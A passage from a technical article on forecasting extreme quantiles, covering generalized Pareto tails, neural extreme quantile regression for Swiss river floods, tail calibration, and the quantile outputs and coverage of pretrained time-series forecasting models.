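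Even the mixture had trouble at extreme levels. At level 0.05, its pinball loss for one-month stock returns was 8.9% lower than that of the point forecast with added errors, but at level 0.01 it was 7.2% higher. He and Zhang attribute this to the mixture's normal components, which make its tails too thin far from the centre. They did not include a quantile head, so their results show how much a wrong shape can worsen a forecast, but not whether estimating the quantiles directly would have been better.

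## River floods rarer than the training data

Switzerland's environment office reports a 100-year flood for the river Aare at Bern, a daily flow that the river should exceed only once in 100 years on average. This is the quantile at level 1 − 1/36,500, or about 0.99997. Engineers can use this fixed value to design flood defences, but the city can't use it to judge whether tomorrow is dangerous. In *Neural Networks for Extreme Quantile Regression* (2022, journal version 2024), Pasche and Engelke forecast the quantile at the same level one day ahead from recent rain and river flow. They trained on 10,349 days, from 1930 to 1958. A sample of that size contains, on average, only 0.28 observations above the true quantile.

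### Levels beyond the largest observation

As in the example with five observations, minimising the pinball loss without inputs gives the sample maximum at every level τ above 1 − 1/n. At these levels, the average number of observations above the true quantile, n(1 − τ), is below 1. With 5,000 observations, it is 0.5 at level 0.9999, and the data do not determine how far above the maximum the quantile should lie.

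In *Extreme Quantile Regression with Deep Learning*, Richards and Huser (2024) drew 10,000 samples of 1,000 observations from each of four distributions. The fitted quantiles were reasonable up to level 0.999, then stayed constant while the true quantiles kept rising. In their heaviest-tailed case, a Fréchet distribution, the sample maximum is 13.5 on average, but the true 0.99999-quantile is 46.4. For a standard normal distribution, the average maximum is 3.2 and the true quantile is 4.3.

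### The generalized Pareto tail

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with such quantiles, makes up for the missing observations with an assumption about the tail. Choose a high threshold u. The probability that an outcome above u exceeds it by more than z is then approximately

(1 + ξz/σ)^(−1/ξ)

This is the generalized Pareto distribution. The scale σ measures the typical size of the excess, and the shape ξ determines how quickly large excesses become rare. A positive shape gives a heavy tail. As the shape approaches zero, the formula approaches the exponential e^(−z/σ). With a negative shape, the distribution has an upper limit of u + σ/|ξ|.

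*Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) compares this result with the central limit theorem. Just as sums of many kinds of random quantities are approximately normal, the tails of most well-known distributions are approximately generalized Pareto above a high threshold. This is because the form of the tail has to be stable. If we raise a threshold on river flow from 300 cubic metres per second to 400 and beyond, and the excesses settle into some form, then raising it further must leave that form unchanged apart from its scale. Only generalized Pareto distributions have this property. If the excesses over a threshold u have scale σ and shape ξ, those over u + v have scale σ + ξv and the same shape.

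To get a quantile, let u be the quantile at an intermediate level τ₀, which the outcome exceeds with probability 1 − τ₀. Multiplying the two probabilities, setting the product equal to 1 − τ and solving for the outcome gives

Q(τ) = Q(τ₀) + (σ/ξ) · [((1 − τ₀)/(1 − τ))^ξ − 1]

The fraction inside the brackets is the number of times rarer the extreme event is than the intermediate one. The table applies the formula with Q(0.8) = 100 and σ = 10:

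| Level τ | ξ = −0.1 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.1 | ξ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 107 | 107 | 107 | 108 |
| 0.99 | 126 | 130 | 135 | 149 |
| 0.999 | 141 | 153 | 170 | 230 |
| 0.9999 | 153 | 176 | 214 | 393 |

Half of the observations above the threshold lie below the 0.9-quantile, where the four tails are almost identical. At level 0.9999, the largest of the four quantiles is more than twice the smallest. A small error in the shape therefore matters most at levels where there are no observations to check it against.

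Such errors are common in small samples. When the shape ξ is estimated from k excesses with no inputs, its large-sample standard error is (1 + ξ)/√k. A sample of 250 observations leaves 50 excesses over the 0.8-quantile. If the true shape is 0.1, the standard error is then about 0.16, and about one estimate in ten is 0.3 or higher. In simulations by Richards and Huser, fitting a generalized Pareto tail above the 0.95-quantile greatly reduced the bias at extreme levels, but the estimates varied more between samples as the level rose.

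### Two networks

The method of Pasche and Engelke, the extreme quantile regression network (EQRN), lets the tail depend on the inputs:

1. A first model, usually a network trained with the pinball loss, predicts the quantile at an intermediate level such as 0.8. One observation in five lies above it, so ordinary quantile regression works.
2. For each observation above its predicted quantile, the forecaster computes the excess. The second network trains only on these observations.
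3. The second network takes the inputs and the predicted intermediate quantile, and outputs the scale and shape. Its loss is the negative log-likelihood of the excesses.
4. The tail formula turns the three numbers into a quantile at any higher level. These quantiles cannot cross.

The intermediate quantile predicted for an observation should come from a model that was not trained on that observation. Otherwise, if the first network overfits, its predictions will follow the training outcomes too closely and the excesses will be too small. Adding the intermediate quantile as an input to the second network also provides information from the observations that network is not trained on. This consistently improved the forecasts in the simulations, and it improved rival methods too.

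Scale and shape are difficult to learn together because an error in one can hide an error in the other. In the example above, a network might learn a scale of 8.2 and a shape of 0.3 instead of 10 and 0.1. The 0.9-quantile would be 106 instead of 107, and the 0.99-quantile 140 instead of 135, but the 0.9999-quantile would be 340 instead of 214. When the true shape is 0.1, the estimates of scale and shape have a correlation of about −0.67 in large samples.

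Pasche and Engelke therefore replace the scale by ν = σ(1 + ξ), whose estimate is uncorrelated with that of the shape in large samples. In the example, ν is 11.0 for one pair and 10.7 for the other, so the data determine ν well and most of the uncertainty is in the shape. The change made training more stable in every setting they tried, though it doesn't add information about the shape. They also suggest keeping the shape between −0.5 and 0.7 to prevent absurd values early in training.

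The network can also use one shape for all inputs and vary only the scale, so that every excess contributes to the estimate of that shape. This helps because the shape is the hardest feature of a tail to estimate, and *Generalized Linear Models for Extremes* (Chen and Zhou, 2026) makes a similar assumption for the same reason. If the true shape varies between inputs, though, sharing one value makes the extreme quantiles too high for some inputs and too low for others.

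### Simulated series

Pasche and Engelke first tested the method on a simulated time series with 7,000 training observations, using 5,000 to fit the weights and 2,000 for validation. Each outcome was the absolute value of a normal variable whose spread depended on the previous five values of two series. The networks were recurrent, meaning that they processed the previous ten time steps in order.

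The competing methods included boosted trees (GBEX), an additive model (EGAM) and a linear time-series model (EXQAR), all designed for extreme quantiles. They also included a random forest without a Pareto tail and two simpler benchmarks that had a Pareto tail with constant parameters. The unconditional benchmark did not use the inputs, and the semi-conditional one used them only for the intermediate quantile.

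At level 0.8, the methods that shared an intermediate quantile were equally accurate by construction. The second network was more accurate only at higher levels, and its advantage grew with the level. EXQAR had about the same bias as the selected network, and the boosted trees' errors varied about as little around their average, but the selected network had the lowest total error. The version with the lowest validation loss used a constant shape.

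That choice suits these data because the limiting shape is zero at every time step. But the limit is inaccurate at a threshold as low as the 0.8-quantile. When the spread is 1, this threshold is 1.28 and the mean excess is 0.47. An exponential tail with that mean puts the 0.9995-quantile at 4.12, but the true value is 3.48. A generalized Pareto tail that also matches the variance has a shape of −0.16 and gives 3.39, so fitting the shape can remove much of the error. However, this tail ends at 4.67, below the true 0.999999-quantile of 4.89.

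A higher threshold would improve the approximation but leave fewer excesses. Among the thresholds they tried, Pasche and Engelke got the lowest error with 0.8, a much lower threshold than usual for data without inputs. They suggest that a network needs more excesses to learn how the tail depends on the inputs. On real data, forecasters can't use validation loss to choose the threshold, because each threshold leaves a different set of excesses to score.

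Three further simulations used independent observations with ten inputs and heavy tails. The true shape parameter depended on one of the inputs and ranged from about 0.10 to 0.33. The network had the lowest error in all three, and its margin again grew with the quantile level. All the extreme-value methods received the true intermediate quantile, so these results exclude the error from estimating it in the first step.

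### The Aare in August 2005

For the Aare, the inputs were the flow at Bern, the flow at a station upstream and rainfall at six places, each over the previous ten days. Three quarters of the training days were used to fit the weights, and these days included roughly 1,550 excesses over the 0.8-quantile. High flows last for several days, so there were far fewer independent floods. The second network had two layers of 16 units, instead of the 256 in the first.

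Pasche and Engelke tested the networks on 20,697 days from 1958 to 2014 without retraining them. The period is a hard test because the largest floods at Bern became more severe in the 1990s, for reasons the environment office could not clearly identify. From 1999 on, the river exceeded the fixed 100-year level several times.

The flood of August 2005 was the largest since measurements began. On 21 August, the day before the river first passed the fixed 100-year level, the network put the probability of passing it at 920 times the usual value. If the usual probability is one in 36,500, the forecast was about 2.5%. That is high enough to justify precautions, but such a flood was still unlikely according to the forecast.

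Pasche and Engelke propose, as an example, a rule that issues a warning whenever the forecast probability of exceeding the 100-year level is at least about 0.3%, or 100 times its usual value. The river exceeded that level in four separate episodes during the test period, and the rule would have given a warning before each. It would also have given about 1.3 warnings a year, or roughly 74 in total, so most would have been false alarms. Four floods are too few to measure the rule's reliability, since a rule that catches only half of such floods would catch all four about 6% of the time.

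The semi-conditional benchmark never reached the alarm threshold during the 2005 flood, which is evidence that the tail has to vary with the inputs. The additive model missed the first day, and EXQAR's forecasts were erratic. The boosted trees came closest to the network, with a clear peak during the flood, but they reacted slightly later and gave a lower probability the day before. The official forecasts at the time underestimated the flood, but they can't be compared numerically because they are no longer available in detail.

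Simpler methods did as well as the network when Pasche and Engelke counted how often the river exceeded the predicted quantiles at each level. The network had slightly more exceedances than expected, and the unconditional model had similar counts. A constant quantile can have the correct coverage over many years and still be useless for flood warnings. A river's true conditional quantiles are unknown, so the evidence that the network is more accurate comes mainly from the simulations.

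### Forest fires in Morocco

In *A simulation study comparing statistical approaches for estimating extreme quantile regression*, El Bernoussi and El Arrouchi (2025) applied the network to a much smaller data set: 427 observations of fires in the Fez-Meknes region of Morocco, 203 for training and 224 for testing. The inputs were each year's highest temperature at each of five sites, so the six training years contain at most 30 different temperatures.

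They compared the network only with a Bayesian regression model for maxima by de Carvalho and colleagues. On the fire data, the network had a root mean squared error of 2.27 and the Bayesian model 35.55. In four simulations, the network's error was between 0.02 and 1.65, while the Bayesian model's was between 341 and 755. Differences this large suggest a failed fit or a mismatch of scales. The Bayesian model's error was also identical to two decimals, 755.18, in two different simulations.

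The study is also weak evidence for the Pareto tail. In the simulations, the intermediate level and the predicted level were both 0.9. The fraction in the tail formula is then 1, the bracket is zero, and the prediction is just the intermediate quantile, which came from a random forest. For the fires, El Bernoussi and El Arrouchi used the network at level 0.95 and the rival method at level 0.99, and they seem to have measured the error against the actual number of fires. A correct 0.95-quantile lies above most outcomes, so a small error does not indicate accuracy.

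The paper also draws conflicting conclusions, calling the rival more effective in one passage and the network superior in others. It includes no simple benchmark. About ten of the 203 training observations should lie above the 0.95-quantile, so ordinary quantile regression or a constant Pareto tail would have been a natural comparison.

### Testing the tail

The method assumes that, for each set of inputs, the excesses over the intermediate quantile approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution, even beyond the range of the data. It also assumes that the relationship between the inputs and the tail does not change after training. Observed excesses can test the first assumption within the range of the data. One common check, usually for data without inputs, is to raise the threshold and refit the tail. If the approximation is good, the estimated shape parameter should stay about the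 same.

*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) proposes two checks on new outcomes. The first divides the number of outcomes above a high threshold t by the number that the forecasts imply, and the ratio should be close to 1. The second looks at the size of the excesses. If F is the forecast distribution, each outcome y above the threshold gets the score

(F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

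If the forecast's tail is correct, these scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For example, if F(t) is 0.8 and F(y) is 0.99, the score is 0.95, and only one excess in 20 should score higher. The paper also shows that a forecast can be calibrated over the whole distribution but not in the tail.

If the forecast shape in the earlier example is 0.3 but the true shape is 0.1, only 1.9% of the excesses would score above 0.95, instead of 5%. Among 200 excesses, that is about four instead of ten, which a forecaster might notice. Among 50, it is one instead of two or three, which could easily be chance. A constant forecast can pass both checks if it is right on average, so repeating them separately for wet and dry days is useful.

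Newer work also distinguishes how often outcomes exceed a threshold from how far they exceed it. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) includes tail calibration in training. *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (2026) corrects finished forecasts above a single threshold, which the forecaster must choose before fitting the correction.

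Extreme fitted quantiles, like other fitted quantiles, tend to cover too few outcomes, and ordinary conformal correction at level 0.9999 would need at least 9,999 calibration observations. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* therefore fits a generalized Pareto tail to the largest calibration scores and uses the upper end of a confidence interval for the required correction, instead of the best estimate. It splits a permitted miss rate of 0.0001 equally between outcomes beyond the true quantile of the scores and the chance that the confidence interval misses that quantile.

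The correction was tested on the Aare with ten years of calibration data and 38 years of test data. Most uncorrected forecasts fell short of the target coverage, while the corrected bounds reached it for every model. At level 0.9999, however, a correct bound would be exceeded only 1.4 times on average in 38 years, and about a quarter of the time it would not be exceeded at all. In simulations, the correction was often too cautious at less extreme levels and for light-tailed data. It also has no finite-sample guarantee, because no method can provide one beyond the range of the data without further assumptions. The test excluded the years after 1999, and therefore the 2005 flood, because the river's behaviour had changed.

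## Pretrained forecasting models that output a fixed set of quantiles

A forecaster with a short record can make up for missing observations by assuming a generalized Pareto tail or by drawing on other series. Pretrained models, also called time-series foundation models, use other series most extensively. Developers train them once on a very large collection of series, and a user enters only the recent history of a new one. Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5, from the electricity-price comparison, are examples. Most recent pretrained models output a fixed set of quantiles, so they too can have crossing quantiles, under-coverage and missing outer levels.

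### What other series contribute

Suppose thousands of drivers have recorded their drives to work. The drivers' average times are normally distributed around 40 minutes, with a standard deviation of 10. Each driver's times are also normally distributed around that driver's average, with a standard deviation of 10. A new driver has recorded only four drives, which averaged 60 minutes.

Minimising the pinball loss on those four mornings gives the longest drive as the 0.9-quantile, but on average only 80% of future drives are no longer than that. A forecaster can instead train one network on everyone's records, with four mornings as the input and the next morning as the outcome. The best possible 0.9-quantile for the new driver is then 70 minutes, which is an expected drive of 56 minutes plus a margin of 14 minutes. The expected drive is below the driver's four-morning average because part of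 that high average is probably chance. The margin would be 12.8 minutes if the driver's true average were known.

The network takes the new driver's record only as an input, so it doesn't have to fit any weights to it. It also learns how much margin to leave for a short record, because its training examples had equally short histories. Across drivers like those in the training data, the bound covers 90% of drives even with four observations.

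This holds only on average, and only if new series resemble those the network was trained on. For a driver whose true average is 80 minutes, the same network's bounds would cover 71% of drives, because it pulls the estimate too far towards 40.

### From related series to unrelated ones

DeepAR, published by David Salinas and colleagues at Amazon in 2017, trains one recurrent network on many related series, such as the sales of different products. It rescales each series by its average size and outputs the parameters of a distribution chosen in advance for the next time step. To forecast further ahead, it draws a random value from that distribution, treats it as an observation, and does the same for each later step. The quantiles are calculated from many paths simulated this way.

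The multi-horizon quantile network of Ruofeng Wen and colleagues outputs the quantiles for all future steps at once and is trained on the pinball loss summed over quantile levels and future steps. It doesn't require choosing a family of distributions, and it doesn't use its own simulated values as inputs, so errors in early steps don't build up in later ones.

Users trained both networks on series like those they wanted to forecast, but from about 2023, researchers trained models on series from many fields and applied them to unrelated series. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) classifies these models by their output. Lag-Llama and the first Moirai and Toto models output named distributions or mixtures of them. The original Chronos, like TabPFN, outputs probabilities for ranges of values, and Sundial generates sample paths. Chronos-2,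 TimesFM, Moirai 2.0 and many other recent models output quantiles.

### Toto 2.0 from input to output

The monitoring company Datadog switched its forecasting model from a mixture of Student-t distributions, which are bell-shaped with heavy tails, to quantiles. *Toto 2.0* (Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues, 2026) describes the new version, which comes as five networks with 4 million to 2.5 billion weights. The mixture output became numerically unstable as Datadog moved to larger networks and more varied data, and it diverged when predictions approached zero.

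The likelihood loss makes such failures possible. For a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom and scale σ, the gradient with respect to the centre can reach 1.15/σ, so if the network predicts a scale of 0.001 for a nearly constant series, an error of 0.0017 produces a gradient of more than 1,000. The gradient of the pinball loss at the nine deciles never exceeds 0.9.

Toto 2.0 produces a forecast as follows:

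1. It subtracts a typical level from the history and divides by a typical spread. It then applies the function log(z + √(z² + 1)), which hardly changes values near zero but turns 1,000 into 7.6.
2. It cuts the result into patches of 32 values, and a small network converts each patch into a vector.
3. It appends empty patches for the future. A forecast of 96 steps needs three.
4. A transformer, a network whose layers let the vectors exchange information, processes all the patches. Some layers combine each patch with earlier ones, and others combine related series that the user has supplied.
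5. The output layer gives nine numbers for each future step, one for each level from 0.1 to 0.9.
6. The model sorts the nine numbers and converts them back to the original units.

The last conversion is valid because an increasing function turns the τ-quantile of a quantity into the τ-quantile of the transformed quantity. The conversion also magnifies errors far from the typical level. An error of 0.5 on the transformed scale corresponds to about half a typical spread near zero, but to about 48 typical spreads at a transformed value of 5.

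During training, the model hides random runs of up to 16 patches and minimises the joint loss on its predictions. The gradient of this loss doesn't depend on the size of the error, and Khwaja and colleagues argue that it therefore gives the usual optimiser, AdamW, little information for choosing step sizes. They replaced AdamW with NorMuon, which balances the size of updates across units.

About 42% of the training data are Datadog's measurements of its own computer systems, such as memory use and response times. The rest are synthetic. The larger models trained on five trillion data points in total, and none of those points came from public forecasting data sets.

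### Benchmark results

Khwaja and colleagues tested Toto 2.0 on three forecasting benchmarks. The table gives each model's average rank by CRPS, where lower is better. Ranks are not comparable across columns because each benchmark has different competitors.

| Model | BOOM | GIFT-Eval | TIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toto 2.0, 2.5 billion weights | 3.88 | 20.3 | 3.43 |
| Toto 2.0, 22 million weights | 5.53 | 26.8 | – |
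| Toto 1.0, 151 million weights | 6.94 | 35.1 | – |
| Chronos-2, 120 million weights | 7.39 | 23.5 | 4.03 |

BOOM is Datadog's own benchmark of monitoring data, which resemble the training data. The other two benchmarks are stronger evidence because they cover fields such as energy, retail and finance that the training data did not include. But ranks can exaggerate small differences. On TIME, the largest Toto model had a CRPS of 0.532, about 3% lower than the 0.549 that *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (Wen, Gifford and colleagues, 2026) reports for Chronos-2.

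Toto 2.0 ranked first on three other benchmarks but not on MUSE, a benchmark of 14 data sets. *Pythia* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces results in which the largest Toto 2.0 model had a quantile loss of 0.494, 10% higher than Chronos-2's 0.449. TimesFM-2.5, Timer-S1 and Moirai 2.0 also had lower losses than Toto.

### Nine, 11 or 21 levels

The most common grid is the nine deciles, which TimesFM-2.5, its successor TimesFM-3, Moirai 2.0 and TiRex all use. Khwaja and colleagues give stability and calibration as the advantages of a quantile head, but these would apply to other grids too. Benchmarks are probably one reason developers choose deciles. *It's TIME* (2026), which introduced the TIME benchmark, uses only the nine deciles from models that output quantiles, so extra levels don't improve a model's score there.

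Chronos-2 outputs 21 quantile levels: 0.01, 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and 0.99. Its developers at Amazon added the outer levels to describe rare events better, for instance in anomaly detection and risk management. *t₀* (2026) describes a model from September 2026 that outputs 11 levels.

Interpolating between the nine deciles adds little error, but it cannot produce quantiles below the 10th percentile or above the 90th, so the widest available interval is the 80% interval. *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026) compares methods for constructing 95% intervals but omits the pretrained models' own intervals because those models output only deciles.

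Many decisions need quantiles above the 0.9 level. If each missing unit costs a shop nine times as much as each unsold unit, the stock level with the lowest expected cost is the 0.9-quantile of demand, because the cost is proportional to the pinball loss at level 0.9. If a missing unit costs 99 times as much, as it might for a spare part that keeps a factory running, the shop needs the 0.99-quantile. It can't infer this from the deciles alone, because two products can have identical deciles and very different 0.99-quantiles.

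Even a dense grid of quantiles for each time step doesn't describe how the steps vary together. Suppose electricity demand in each of 24 hours is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. The hourly quantiles are the same whether the hours are independent or perfectly positively correlated, but the 0.9-quantile of the daily total lies 63 above its mean in the first case and 308 above it in the second.

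Yao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers*, measured the cost of ignoring this dependence. Their quantile network, which was not pretrained, forecast the power use of a cluster of 448 graphics processors. The network's errors in consecutive steps had correlations between 0.84 and 0.90. Drawing each step independently from the predicted quantiles made simulated peaks too high, so the operator would hold too much reserve power. Arranging the draws to follow the pattern of past errors cut the cost of reserves and shortfalls by 7% to 11%.

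### Coverage on series of 24 to 200 observations

Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, tested pretrained models on short records. They simulated 7,200 series from nine known processes, with 24, 48, 96 or 200 observations each, and forecast the next 12 steps. They focused on TimesFM-3, which Google released in August 2026.

Short records did not reduce its average coverage. At each of the four lengths, its 80% intervals covered between 80.2% and 83.4% of outcomes, while the classical methods' intervals covered too few outcomes with 24 observations, as the example of the drivers would lead one to expect. Average coverage over all lengths was 81.4% for TimesFM-3, 81.2% for TimesFM-2.5, 78.9% for Chronos-2 and 79.4% for AutoARIMA, a program that selects a classical linear model for each series and fits it.

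Large errors above and below 80% offset each other in these averages. For individual combinations of process and length, TimesFM-3's coverage ranged from 58.3% to 92.1%. Its average distance from 80% was 4.7 percentage points, compared with 6.6 for AutoARIMA.

TimesFM-3's advantage in accuracy also depended on the record being short. On one seasonal process with 24 monthly observations, its point forecasts had a 42% lower error than AutoARIMA's. With 48 or more observations, AutoARIMA's error was 21% to 24% lower than TimesFM-3's, though AutoARIMA had the advantage of being given the 12-month length of the seasonal cycle. A forecast that repeated the previous year's values was more accurate than TimesFM-3 on this process at every record length.

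### Coverage on real data

*Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025), an early study of real series, found that five pretrained models were better calibrated than two baselines. The pretrained models had no general tendency to produce intervals that were too narrow or too wide. However, measurements for two models from 2026 show under-coverage.

The first is Pythia, which Dai and colleagues built from parts of Chronos-2, including its quantile output layer. They tested two versions, Tiny and Small, on 1,189,817 outcomes from MUSE, which they divided into 29 groups by data set, frequency and forecast length. Averaged over the groups, the nominal 80% intervals covered 74.6% of outcomes for Tiny and 71.8% for Small.

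For the second model, *t₀*, the shortfall was much smaller. Over all outcomes, coverage was within 1.4 percentage points of the stated level at each of the 11 levels, and the coverage of two central intervals was 1.6 and 2.2 points too low. The *t₀* paper also reports that the quantiles were too low on data sets with few forecast steps, which hardly affect the pooled figure. An error of 1.4 points is more serious at extreme levels. At level 0.95, it would raise the share of outcomes above the forecast quantile from 5% to 6.4%.

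Pooling can also hide errors within a single forecast. If a 0.9-quantile covers 95% of outcomes one step ahead and 85% of outcomes 12 steps ahead, the two errors may cancel in the average. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* therefore measures coverage separately for each step, and also for high and low predicted values. It proves that neither refinement can reduce the average error. In tests on many models and data sets, the refined measure was always larger than the pooled one.

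The same study tried to correct the forecasts afterwards. It used the earliest 20% of forecasts to estimate how often outcomes fell below each predicted quantile, then relabelled the quantiles with those frequencies. This reduced the average calibration error at individual steps for only 62% of the combinations of model and data set. The method is also limited by a grid that ends at 0.9. If only 85% of outcomes fall below the highest output, relabelling makes it the 0.85-quantile, and the forecast no longer contains a 0.9-quantile.

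Conformal correction can add the missing level because it shifts the bound instead of relabelling it. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) points out that pretrained models need no training data from the new series, which leaves more of its history for calibration. Even so, a 0.99 bound requires 99 past errors, or more than eight years of monthly data, and successive errors in a time series are seldom exchangeable.

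### Crossing in unsorted outputs

Toto 2.0 sorts its quantiles, which hides any crossings. Dai and colleagues left Pythia's outputs unsorted and counted the forecasts in which at least one of the nine deciles was out of order. These made up an average of 1.8% of forecasts across the 29 groups for both versions. On a German data set with observations every 15 minutes, the share was between 11% and 15%. Its three groups account for more than two thirds of Tiny's average. In the other 26 groups, about 0.5% of Tiny's forecasts had a crossing.

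Tiny's crossings also seem to become more common with longer forecasts, rising from 1.3% for short ones to 3.6% for long ones. However, much of the increase arises because the German data set is one of only five groups with long forecasts but one of 14 with short ones. The counts include crossings of any size, so they do not show whether the German forecasts were seriously wrong or merely had deciles very close together.

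In simulations by Ebrahim and colleagues, TimesFM-3's raw quantile outputs crossed in 32% to 46% of forecast steps on one process and almost never on the others, probably because that process has deciles that are very close together. It represents a product that nobody buys in 70% of periods, so the true quantiles at levels 0.1 to 0.7 are all zero. Even a tiny error can then put the predicted quantiles in the wrong order, as in the beta data of Brettin and Zanna. Sorting the outputs is enough to correct this kind of crossing.

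Pretraining helped little on this process. Using the deciles of each series' own history as the forecast gave a slightly lower pinball loss than TimesFM-3 at every length, including 24 observations. The simulated sales were independent from one period to the next, which favours this simple method.

A pretrained model can also rule out crossings by design. Yehya, Pantea and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the effects of the patch size in Time Series Foundation Models*, replaced the distributional head of a Toto-style network with one that first outputs the median, then adds positive increments to get the higher quantiles and subtracts positive increments to get the lower ones. This treats both tails alike, whereas the increment networks in the earlier simulations started from the lowest quantile and often estimated it badly. The paper studies patch sizes and does not compare this head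 with sorting.

### A quantile above the median as the point forecast

Pretrained models usually give their median as the point forecast. In *Peak-Aware Short-Term Load Forecasting Across Distribution Grid Aggregation Levels*, Chattopadhyay, Oelhaf and colleagues (2026) tried other quantiles with Chronos-2 and the older Chronos-Bolt. They forecast electricity demand one day ahead for Swiss postal areas and for British substations and local power lines. They compared 11 quantile levels between 0.5 and 0.99 on a small validation set and selected 0.65 or 0.70 in every case.

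For the substations, Chronos-2's forecasts at the 0.65 and 0.70 quantile levels had the lowest overall error. A correct median would have the lowest expected absolute error, so this suggests that the model's forecasts were too low. If its forecast distributions were normal with the right spread, and the true median lay at its 0.65-quantile, its 0.9-quantile would cover only about 81% of outcomes.

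The selected quantile levels are weaker evidence of bias than they appear, because Chattopadhyay and colleagues chose them partly by their errors at times of high demand, which they identified from the actual demand. Demand at times chosen because it was high tends to exceed even a correct median, so this criterion favours higher quantiles whether or not the model is biased. It also gives Chronos-2 an advantage over the boosted trees, whose point forecasts had no similar adjustment, so part of the 20% to 51% reduction in peak errors may come from the choice of quantile.

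### Fine-tuning on a few hundred months

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a pretrained model on the series of interest. With few observations, it can make forecasts less accurate. Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *MACROCAST*, cite an experiment by Guerron-Quintana and colleagues, who fine-tuned Chronos-2 on a short sample of macroeconomic data. The fine-tuned model was less accurate than the original for most variables and forecast lengths. Guerron-Quintana and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which replaced general patterns from pretraining with peculiarities of the sample.

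Carriero and colleagues fine-tune on simulated data instead. Their model, MACROCAST, has only about one million weights and outputs nine deciles. They first trained it on about ten million synthetic series. For each forecast date, they took the 126 US monthly series available at the time, which in the early years had only 200 to 500 months of data. They fitted several standard economic models to these series, simulated new data from the models, and also recombined blocks of the real data. This gave 2,100 artificial panels of 400 months each. Fine-tuning on random pieces of these panels took nine minutes.

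The panels contain 840,000 months, but all their information comes from the real months and the assumptions of the economic models. Like the repeated rows in Cannon's network, they enlarge the training set without adding evidence. They help because the network trains on many plausible histories and can't simply memorise the real one.

MACROCAST was more accurate than a simple autoregression for about 80% of the combinations of series and forecast length, and more accurate than Chronos-2 in most comparisons. Carriero and colleagues tested only the median, so these results are evidence for the point forecasts but not for the intervals. They left the model's nine quantiles unsorted and note that the quantiles may cross.

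### Test data in the training set

A pretrained model may have seen the test data during training. According to Ebrahim and colleagues, Meyer and colleagues (2025) analyzed 401 data sets that researchers had used to evaluate 22 models. Only about 6% had never been in any model's training data.

Even a little memorisation can change a ranking. If all test cases are equally difficult and a model has memorised the exact outcomes of 5% of them, its average loss falls by 5%, which is more than the 3% gap between Toto 2.0 and Chronos-2 on TIME. Coverage also becomes misleading, because even very narrow intervals around memorised outcomes contain them. A conformal correction based on such cases would be too small for new data, where the model's errors are larger.

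Statistical agencies revise their first estimates of figures such as economic growth several times, on average by more than one percentage point at an annual rate. Carriero and colleagues point out that a model trained on the revised figures has learned from information that no forecaster had at the time. MACROCAST avoids this by using only the figures available on each date.

Wen and colleagues measured the effect of overlap by training the same network on two collections of data. Only the larger one included series from data sets behind 23 of the 97 GIFT-Eval tasks. The network trained on it scored better on the full benchmark, but on the 74 remaining tasks its advantage shrank and its CRPS was slightly worse. On TIME, which was in neither collection, it was slightly better, with a CRPS of 0.549 against 0.556. Part of its lead on GIFT-Eval therefore came from the overlap, while the larger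 and more varied training data probably helped on TIME.

Testing on observations from after the training period also guards against overlap between the training and test data. Ebrahim and colleagues did this with 101 macroeconomic series and found no statistically significant difference between TimesFM-3 and the classical methods. This doesn't prove that overlap explains the model's success elsewhere. On the simulated series, which could not have been in its training data, TimesFM-3 had the lowest average error in 16 of 36 combinations of process and length, more than any single classical method.
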